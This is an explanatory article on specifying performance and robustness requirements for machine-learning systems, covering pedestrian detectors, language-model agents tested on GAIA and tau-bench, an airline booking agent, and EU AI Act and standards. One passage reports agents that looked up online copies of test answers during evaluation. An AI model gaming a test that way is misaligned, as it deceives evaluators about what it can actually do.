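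The effect can be large enough to change whether a model passes. In an example from Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety*, the measured recall was 98%, but a conservative estimate was 96%. Accounting for the model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence scores match how often it is right, lowered the estimate to about 95%. If the requirement were 97%, the model would pass on the measured figure but fail on both estimates.

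The calculation is weak when a number like 0.9 is only an expert's impression, because it makes that impression look more precise than it is. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) reports that few practitioners have adopted such methods, mainly because they take extra effort and come with too little guidance. A team without that guidance can still state a confidence bound and list its doubts about the data separately.

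### Searching for failures and repairing them

Testers can also look for failures deliberately. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REAL, which uses failures to improve both a system and its requirements. A program generates simulated scenarios from a list of permitted people, surroundings and behaviours, and favours those in which the car breaks a requirement. Engineers set aside failures outside the ODD and group the rest by cause. They then change the training data, the model, the rest of the system or the requirement, and test again.

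In a simulated braking system, the original detector consistently missed children. It also missed them in fog at the simulator's 50% setting, which the team considered a plausible condition for the car. The team tried several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger model | Mean average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Training on 1,000 more examples of children | Collisions fell from 100% to 0% in scenarios that had failed, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
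| Training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |
| Stating limits on visibility, delay and confidence | Clearer requirements |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger model's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.6 to 7.2 ms per image. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 ms, so the late braking probably had another cause.

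The 8% collision rate comes from only 25 runs, 2 of which ended in a collision, and is compatible with a true rate of up to 23%. The original fog test had five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the team repeated it with five, a perfect result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

This kind of search can prove that a system breaks a requirement, but it can't show that the system meets one. It also doesn't estimate how often failures would happen in traffic, because it deliberately looks for difficult scenarios. After a repair, testers need scenarios that the developers have not seen. They should also be wary of repairs that only narrow the operational design domain (ODD), because the car then has to recognise the excluded conditions and stop driving in them.

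### Signs of a badly written requirement

Some failed tests reveal a fault in the requirement, and so do some passes. Lee (2015), in *Uncertainty in Demonstrating Requirements*, observes that engineers often state requirements as if they were certain, while the evidence for them is not. A reviewer can look for that problem and for these others before testing begins:

| Warning sign | Example | Remedy |
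|---|---|---|
| It gives no confidence level | "Find 93% of pedestrians" | Add "with 95% confidence" and say what counts as one sample |
| The test uses a different limit | SMIRK's 1% of runs became 3% | Keep the limit in one place and refer to it |
| A perfect model could fail | "Accuracy" calculated over images without pedestrians | Define what to count and what to divide by |
| A useless model could pass | A limit on misses alone, which a detector meets by always reporting a pedestrian | Add a limit on false alarms |
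| It counts the wrong thing | Missed frames, when the hazard is a missed person | Set a limit per pedestrian or encounter |
| One group can fail unnoticed | The construction worker | Set a floor for each group |
| It covers "all situations" without listing them | SMIRK's first robustness requirement | List the conditions and their ranges |
| The threshold comes from another system | SMIRK's 93%, taken from an example in AMLAS | Derive it from this system's hazards |
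| Nobody could afford the test | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures an hour | Derive thresholds for the parts that testers can check |
| It ignores a monitor that can overrule the model | A miss rate of 0.18% that becomes 3.2% with the cage | Set the limit for the whole component |

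## Requirements for language models and agents

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised models, which have a fixed task and labelled examples. A pedestrian detector, for example, takes an image and returns a set of boxes. A language model accepts almost any text, and an agent built on one can carry out a chain of actions, such as finding a customer's booking, cancelling it and issuing a refund. Performance and robustness requirements still make sense for an agent, but they are harder to write because an agent has no obvious operational design domain (ODD), it can give different results on identical inputs, and its buyer has usually never seen the training data.

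### Open-ended inputs and unknown training data

An operational design domain (ODD) for a car lists roads, weather and speeds, but nobody can list everything that customers might type to a language model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers usually define reliability as the probability of working without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. It argues that this definition can't yet be applied to agents, because their tasks are open-ended and conditions shift as software and users' habits change. Failure is also hard to define, because an agent can reach the right result unsafely, for example by skipping the identity check on a caller who turns out to be the account holder.

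This argument applies best to general-purpose agents. An airline can limit its agent to a list of tasks, tools and languages, and pass everything else to staff. That list can serve as the ODD, although customers can still word their requests however they like.

Companies that sell language models rarely publish all their training data, so the airline can't tell whether a request differs from it. It therefore can't apply the AMLAS definition of robustness literally and has to define each change relative to its own usual conditions. It also can't be sure that a public test is new to the model. Some agents can look up the answers during a test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for Rabanser and colleagues' results, describes agents that went straight to online copies of the test answers. The team blocked access to those copies and removed the answers from a folder the agents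 could read.

### Different results from identical runs

In Pai's formula for the probability of failure, each input counts as 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the 1 or 0 becomes a probability q(x):

Pr(failure) = Σ q(x) · Pr(x), summed over all inputs x.

Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Some variation remains, according to Rabanser and colleagues, partly because rounding in the provider's computers depends on how many other requests they are processing. Testers therefore need to run each task several times to estimate q(x).

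### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two public benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent serves customers played by another language model and succeeds only if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

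The team ran each task five times under normal conditions, then tested three kinds of change separately:

| Score | What changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt robustness | The wording of the request | Another model, GPT-4o, writes five paraphrases per task, with typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments |
| Environment robustness | The format of data and tools | Renamed fields, different date and time formats, extra layers around a tool's response |
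| Fault robustness | Whether tools work | Each call to a tool has a 0.2 probability of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error |

Each score is the ratio of the agent's accuracy with the change to its accuracy without it, capped at 1:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_baseline, 1).

An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 60% after rewording has a prompt robustness of 0.75.

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by calculating the share p of runs in which the agent completes each task, then averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall reliability score is the mean of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately because an average could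 hide rare but serious harm.

### Accuracy, reliability and rewording

Accuracy rose much more than reliability over the 26 months between the first and last releases. The table shows τ-bench scores for six of the agents. The Gemini scores come from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. The others come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

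| Model | Released | Accuracy | Fault | Environment | Prompt | Outcome consistency | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 59.0% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
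| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Reliability lagged behind accuracy partly because it started higher and had less room to rise. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the shortfall from perfect accuracy shrank by 74%, and the shortfall from perfect reliability by 63%. The lag is clearer on GAIA. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.2%, which removed 61% of the shortfall, while reliability rose from 0.74 to 0.84, which removed 38%.

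Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and all kept at least 91% when formats changed. The effect of rewording varied much more, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench limits the damage from a misreading because only a few sequences of actions make sense there. On GAIA, an agent that slightly misreads a question may begin an entirely different web search.

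Because these scores are ratios, a weak agent can still score highly. Claude 3 Haiku's three robustness scores average 0.98, although it completes only about one task in five.

### Doubts about the scores

The near-perfect fault scores are weaker evidence than they look. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail, which happens in

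0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls.

An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in only about 19% of its tasks. Most of those faults, such as timeouts and server errors, are easy to recognise. Incomplete, malformed and empty results make up 10% of faults, so they reach the agent about once in 480 calls. They may be more dangerous, because an agent could take an empty result to mean there are no flights.

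Some paraphrases also change the task. In one of the paper's airline examples, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags "with me", which could mean hand luggage. In a GAIA example, the original asks about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the paraphrase names Paris, which makes the question easier. An agent's prompt score may therefore partly reflect the quality of the paraphrases. Testers should check that each paraphrase keeps every fact and adds none before using it to test a requirement.

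The number of runs per task is also uncertain. The paper describes five runs of each of the 26 τ-bench tasks, or 130 in total, but no whole number of successes in 130 gives GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%. Three runs of each task would fit, with 62 successes in 78, and the other scores in the table also fit three runs. Either way, 26 tasks is a small sample. GPT-5.5's environment score of 0.92 represents a drop of less than two tasks' worth of successes, which could easily be chance.

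Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used only two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop of actions. A different scaffold could change the results. They used another language model to judge safety. Setting the temperature to zero where possible may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The format changes left out many that happen in practice, such as a new version of a booking system. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures.

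Since the scaffold matters, a requirement should apply to the whole agent, as it does to an ML component. The airline should retest the agent whenever the provider updates the model.

### Two objections to measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably.

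The formula for outcome consistency supports the objection only when accuracy is high. If an agent's accuracy is a, its consistency is at least (2a − 1)². At 99% accuracy the minimum is 0.96, so a separate measure adds little. At 80% it is 0.36, so agents with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. High accuracy on the original wording doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy after rewording, so models still need to be tested on reworded inputs, just as vision models need to be tested in bad weather.

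The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would not be very useful. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users of their measures can leave out any that don't suit the application. For a booking agent, it makes sense to require the same outcome each time but not the same order of steps, unless an auditor needs to follow them.

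### Choosing changes that match the use

Tests with rewording, changed formats and faults suit a booking agent, but other uses need other tests. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested medical AI models with 40 kinds of change to their inputs, 28 of them specific to medicine. When models answered questions about images without extra training for the task, the medical models' scores fell by less than 20%, while the score of the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 54%. Models fine-tuned, or trained further for a task, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, lost nearly twice as much performance as those given full fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on robustness tests of the original.

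The list of changes can also come from the intended use. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a benchmark of tissue images from 34 medical centres, which differ in stains, scanners and surgical techniques. The benchmark measures whether a model's internal features group the images by biology or by hospital. It does not measure diagnoses, so a hospital would still need a threshold for correct diagnoses at each centre. The paper studies vision models, but an airline could similarly list the booking systems, customer groups and writing styles that its agent will encounter.

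Some uses need fewer tests. Under *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of reporting guidelines for language models in health economics, robustness checks may matter less when software sends the model tightly standardised prompts, but researchers who omit the checks should explain why. An agent that receives requests only through a web form with fixed choices might not need a requirement to handle reworded requests, though it would still need one to handle tool failures.

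Whichever input changes a model is tested on, the results need to be reported separately for each change. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that models with similar benchmark scores responded very differently to stress tests such as missing images and changed answer formats. The paper also averages five such tests into one robustness score, which could hide a failure in any one of them.

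### Requirements for a customer-service agent

Suppose an airline wants an agent to change and cancel bookings. The main hazard is that the agent changes a booking the customer wanted to keep, leaving them without a flight. Suppose the airline accepts this outcome in at most 1 request in 10,000. It emails customers a summary of every change, and they notice nine in ten unwanted changes soon enough to reverse them. The agent may therefore make an unwanted change in at most 1 request in 1,000. Staff have time to take over 10% of requests, so the agent must complete the other 90%.

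The performance requirement might read:

*For requests in English to change or cancel a booking, the agent shall complete at least 90% and make an unwanted change in at most 0.1%. Tests shall show both with 95% confidence, counting each request as one sample. A request is complete when the booking database matches what the customer asked for and the airline's rules allow.*

The robustness requirement keeps both limits and lists the changes:

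*The agent shall meet both limits separately in each of these conditions:*

| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Rewording | Typing errors, abbreviations, fragments and reordered facts, with no fact added or lost |
| Changed tool formats | Renamed or reordered fields, 12-hour and 24-hour times, and three listed date formats |
| Brief tool failure | One call per request times out or returns an error, an incomplete result or nothing, and the next call works |

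*If a tool is still failing after 30 s, the agent shall make no further changes and shall pass the conversation to staff.*

The last sentence is a hand-over requirement, like the one for a black camera, because no agent can cancel a booking while the cancellation tool is down. Testers should also include timeouts that occur after a change has gone through, because an agent that repeats the call might rebook the customer twice. The Princeton pseudocode doesn't cover this case, because a call that ends in a fault never reaches the real tool.

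The limit on unwanted changes largely determines the size of the test. Under the zero-failure rule, testers need 2,995 requests without an unwanted change, plus another 2,995 for each of the three robustness conditions, or 11,980 in total. GPT-5.5 completed 79.5% of its τ-bench runs and broke at least one of the safety rules in 6.4% of them. Those tasks may be harder than the airline's usual requests, and not every broken rule is an unwanted change, but 6.4% is still far above the limit. Rabanser and colleagues argue that requirements should be stricter for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person approves. If staff approved every change before it took effect, the airline could set a looser limit based on the share of errors they catch.

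The requirement above covers one change at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) simultaneously varies the number of repeated runs, the strength of the changes to a task and the level of tool faults. Combining task changes with tool faults is worth adding to the requirement, because customers may well write hurried messages while the airline's systems are failing. Like τ-bench, *ReliabilityBench* scores an agent by the final state it produces, which avoids penalising harmless differences in wording. Its scores are not a guide to current agents, because the models it names, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are too old.

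### A third requirement for consistency

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of requests. Agent A always completes the same nine requests in ten, while agent B has a 90% chance of completing any request on each attempt. If testers run every request five times, agent A completes 90% of the requests all five times, while agent B completes only about 59% (0.9⁵) all five times.

If each customer asks once, both agents cause the same number of failures on average, so the performance requirement may be enough. Consistency matters more when customers can ask again. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. Someone who isn't entitled to a refund could keep asking such an agent until it approved one. Even if the agent wrongly approved only 5% of attempts, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting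 at least one approval. Agent A's failures are also easier to manage, because the airline can find the requests that the agent always fails and send them to staff.

A third requirement could therefore read:

*When testers run each request five times, the agent shall complete at least 85% of requests in all five runs.*

Agent A passes and agent B fails. This is a second performance requirement rather than a robustness requirement, because the input and equipment stay the same between runs.

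A minimum for the outcome consistency score would be a poor substitute, because the score is also high for an agent that fails every time. On GAIA, an agent with 12.9% accuracy and one with 73.3% both score 0.84. The score is also too high on average when there are few runs. A task on which the agent succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three. The airline needs to measure consistency on its own tasks as well, because GPT-5.5's combined score for consistency of outcomes, steps and costs is 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

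Five runs can reveal an agent that often changes its answer, but they can't rule out a rare failure, so the airline still needs the much larger test for unwanted changes.

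## What laws and standards ask for

A company that sells a high-risk AI system in the European Union will have to convince others that the system meets legal requirements. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, requires such systems to be accurate and robust but sets no threshold for either. Standards bodies are still writing most of the documents that would fill in the details.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

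The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, places these duties on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market:

| Paragraph | Duty | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep it up throughout the system's life | Which level is appropriate |
| 3 | Declare the levels of accuracy and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use | Which metrics, and on what data |
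| 4 | Make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in it or its environment | Which faults, and when to stop improving |
| 4 | If the system keeps learning in use, limit the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs | How far to reduce the risk |
| 5 | Make the system resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | Which attacks, and how strong |

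Paragraph 2 is addressed to the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

"As resilient as possible" is hard to turn into a requirement because it sets no minimum and no clear stopping point. Adding another camera, for example, would nearly always make a car a little more resilient. The requirement writer still has to name each fault and the lowest acceptable result with that fault.

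The article also divides the subject differently from AMLAS. A failed lidar clearly falls under paragraph 4. Ordinary fog fits better under the general duty in paragraph 1, because it is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency. Inputs designed to make a model fail, such as a stop sign with a misleading sticker, come under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A provider with an AMLAS safety case has probably put its evidence about stickers under robustness, and should add a cross-reference so that an assessor can find it.

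### Whether a fallback is compulsory

Under paragraph 4, providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" makes these measures optional, so the article doesn't require every high-risk system to have a fallback.

Spain's AI supervisory agency is stricter in its guide to robustness (AESIA, 2025), which concludes that a system "must be prepared to interrupt its operation" whenever its robustness can't be adequately guaranteed. The guide quotes recital 75 of the Act, which gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it meets anomalies or leaves its predetermined boundaries. However, the recital says only "may", and the guide isn't legally binding. The difference hardly matters for severe faults, because a car whose only camera has gone black can't be appropriately robust without some fallback.

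### Declaring accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy metrics but not robustness metrics. The requirements on the European Commission's *Article 13* page partly close this gap. The instructions for use must state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity" for which the provider has tested the system, and describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. The provider must therefore declare a level of robustness, but "including its metrics" applies most naturally to accuracy. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page refers more broadly to "performance metrics".

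In practice, a level of robustness means little without a metric. A hospital can't do much with the statement that a model has "high robustness to image noise". For a model that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, the instructions might instead read, with illustrative numbers:

*In adults X-rayed on a fixed scanner, the model finds at least 93% of tuberculosis cases and wrongly flags at most 10% of patients without the disease. Tests showed both with 95% confidence on each of the four listed scanner models, counting each patient once. On portable scanners the model found only 80% of cases, so staff should not rely on a negative result.*

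This covers the accuracy levels and metrics, the robustness level, and a circumstance that lowers robustness. It also gives the hospital something to check against its own patients.

### Which systems the duties cover, and when

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026. There are now several routes:

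| System | How the requirements reach it | From |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, grading and policing | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Directly, if the system is high-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through new health and safety requirements in the EU's machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
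| Cars, trains and aircraft | Through each sector's own rules | No single date |

The last row matters for most of the examples in this field. Article 15 will not apply directly to a pedestrian detector in a car. Instead, when the Commission writes rules for AI safety components in these sectors, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account", which leaves it room to adapt them.

The Omnibus also narrows the term "safety component". A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that detects a hand in a lift door would qualify, but one that only shortens waiting times would not. Since the provider determines the intended purpose, an assessor should check that people's safety doesn't depend on a system sold as a convenience.

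A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type of system before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A team that plans to retrain its model after the deadline should settle early whether the new version counts as a significant change.

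### The state of the harmonised standards

A provider can meet the Act's requirements in any way it can justify, but if it follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption starts only after the Commission has reviewed the published standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

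The European Commission asked for specifications on accuracy and robustness as separate areas. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the standards, first planned to cover both in one document. In 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, listed this document as Part 2, "Accuracy and robustness". By July 2026, Part 2 had become a standard on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness Part 5, and DIN opened its project on robustness on 4 August 2026. The Spanish guide still refers readers to the old Part 2 for both subjects.

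The split doesn't determine whether engineers should write separate requirements. But a provider who ties performance thresholds to PODs, as Shahbeigi and colleagues propose, will probably have to show which rows are evidence under each part.

EN 18286, the standard on quality management, is further along. Voting closed in June 2026, and Portail Qualité lists it as published, though CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page marks it as not harmonised. It covers how a provider organises its work and does not set a threshold for a model.

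CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a way to publish the delayed standards sooner. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote and publish the standard, then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. The first edition could therefore contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out, which makes the second edition worth reading closely.

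If the standards on accuracy and robustness aren't ready by December 2027, the duties will still apply unless lawmakers postpone them again. Without those standards, providers would have to justify their metrics and thresholds directly against the wording of Article 15.

### General or sector-specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will help providers much even when they arrive. Robustness depends on what must stay stable and what changes, so a standard for every kind of system can give little detail on either. They found that existing and planned documents on robustness cover almost only neural networks, and treat those as a uniform group. A provider still has to choose which changes to test against, which tests to use and what thresholds to set, and two providers of similar products could choose very differently. Standards also cost money to read, which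 makes it harder for outsiders to check what a provider has followed.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. It also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to use. Tamponi and colleagues consider it hardly feasible for requirements to be both that general and that prescriptive, but accept that general standards are easier to develop and maintain. General standards also cover new products that no sector's standards address yet, and they let a company that sells to both hospitals and factories work with one set of terms instead of two.

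Their own proposal keeps the general standards and adds a standard for each domain beneath them. Each domain standard would list the changes that systems are likely to meet, with their causes and possible remedies. A public repository would link these to current tests and benchmarks, and providers could suggest additions. This would have helped the crossing detector's developers, who had no images of fog. But providers might treat the list as complete and never look for conditions missing from it.

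Even a standard for cars alone couldn't set a single threshold for how far away a model must detect pedestrians, because that distance depends on the car's speed and brakes. But a general standard can reasonably require every provider to state a threshold, derive it from a hazard and test the model against it in each listed condition. A sector standard can then list the conditions and give a method for deriving the threshold.

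### The ISO/IEC standards

The international bodies ISO and IEC publish a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal verification. Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most useful to someone writing requirements but is still a draft. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated it for comment in December 2025, and the vote on that version has since closed.

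The draft defines performance as how well a system works in typical conditions, and robustness as how that performance changes in unusual, extreme or unwanted ones. This is close to the distinction in the lane-detection study, although the draft calls the ODD the "domain". The same measurement can be used for either. For example, testing a model on foggy images is performance analysis if the team wants to improve the model, and robustness assessment if it wants to see whether the model withstands fog.

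The draft also counts a change in the mix of users as a robustness concern. Its example is a speech recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. Setting a minimum performance requirement for each group guards against this.

Unlike the sorting questions for the ODD, the draft extends robustness beyond the intended domain. In its example, developers test a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany on Austrian speakers. They don't promise that it will work in Austria, but users can learn from the result what to expect there. A safety case can include the results of such tests as information without requiring the model to pass them.

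Several of the draft's rules are worth adopting now:

- Developers specify the changes, metrics and thresholds before testing, and justify the thresholds.
- They test each change separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations.
- They check the model again after moving it to different hardware, where lower numerical precision can alter its answers.
- They keep testing it in use against the same thresholds, more often when the risk is higher.

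Two other rules in the draft need tightening for safety work. If nobody sets a threshold at the start, the draft lets developers set one after measuring the model's baseline performance, so they could choose whatever level the model already achieves. One of the draft's methods also counts a system as robust if its score drops by less than a set amount, even if the system is a poor detector to begin with. The draft leaves performance to other standards, so the writer of a safety requirement must add a minimum performance level.

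ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, provides the draft's vocabulary. It calls performance "functional correctness" and includes robustness under reliability. Lewis and colleagues keep robustness and reliability separate, so a contract that uses either word should cite the definition it follows. A new edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is in preparation.

### A Spanish test for false police reports

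AESIA shows how a regulator might apply these ideas outside vehicles. It describes robustness as preserving accuracy on inputs that are new to the model but within its domain. This description combines two ideas, AMLAS's comparison of inputs with the training data and the ODD. AESIA covers accuracy in a separate guide and lets the provider choose the metrics and thresholds for both accuracy and robustness.

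One of the guide's examples is a system that flags false reports to the police. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and measures how much the system's answers vary. If a replacement removes the word "not", the right answer may change too, so somebody has to check the altered reports. The guide notes that the worst error is to classify a true report as false, because the police may then fail to act on it. The requirement should therefore limit that error separately instead of counting all changed answers alike.

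### Road vehicles, aviation and nuclear sites

Car makers divide hazards by whether a part has failed. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers look for the "triggering conditions" that lead to such failures. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. Under AMLAS, low sun and a failed camera would both come under robustness, but a car maker would normally deal with them under different standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI. None of the three sets a minimum recall for a pedestrian detector, and none is a law, though a customer can require them in a contract.

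In aviation, EASA's guidance separates robustness from ordinary performance and divides it into stability under small changes and behaviour in adverse conditions. The guidance isn't binding, and the applicant must propose the thresholds. Engineers can also consult ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on certifying aircraft systems that contain ML.

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave. This makes hazard analysis very difficult and limits what testing can achieve. The report recommends that engineers consider the whole system, including its human supervisors, before they analyse the hazards of the AI component, the same order as in the crossing example.

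Adelard's report, which advises the regulator and doesn't bind operators, mostly assumes that a model stops learning before it enters service. If the model kept learning, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible. The AI Act and the ISO/IEC draft both allow for models that keep learning. The draft requires tests of each updated model on old as well as new data, but those tests cover only updates that have already happened. For a safety-critical model, freezing each version and testing it before release is easier.

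| Document | Status in December 2026 | Performance and robustness | Threshold | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Named separately but not defined | None | Yes, once the duties apply |
| EN 18229, Parts 4 and 5 | In preparation | Separate parts | Not yet known | No, but could give a presumption of conformity |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Defined separately | Developer sets and justifies it | No |
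| ISO/IEC 25059 | New edition in preparation | Separate characteristics | None | No |
| ISO 21448 | Published | Organised by triggering conditions | Developer sets it | No |
| EASA guidance | Published | Separate objectives | Applicant proposes it | No |

### What a writer can reuse

A team that sells in several sectors doesn't need to start again for each of them. Most of the evidence can stay in one file, although some of the decisions behind it will differ:

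| Evidence | Where it helps | Decision left to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| A written ODD | Defines the "domain" in the ISO/IEC draft and supports the intended purpose under the AI Act | Which conditions are typical |
| Metrics, with a rule for what counts as one sample | Article 15, paragraph 3 | Which errors do the most harm |
| A threshold derived from a hazard | Supplies the justification that the ISO/IEC draft requires | How much risk is acceptable |
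| A score for each listed condition | Article 13, and the search for triggering conditions in cars | Which combinations to test |
| A hand-over plan with time limits | Article 15, paragraph 4 | Which faults are too severe for the model |
| A schedule for retesting | The duty to perform consistently throughout the system's life | How often to retest |

The acceptable level of risk is the hardest of these decisions to carry over to other fields. Aviation offers the most guidance because its safety assessments set a permitted probability for each class of failure, which gave Pai a starting point. A car maker usually has to argue for a starting figure, for example by comparison with a careful human driver. A hospital has to weigh missed cases against false alarms, and it can accept many more false alarms if the next step is a cheap, quick second test than if it is surgery.
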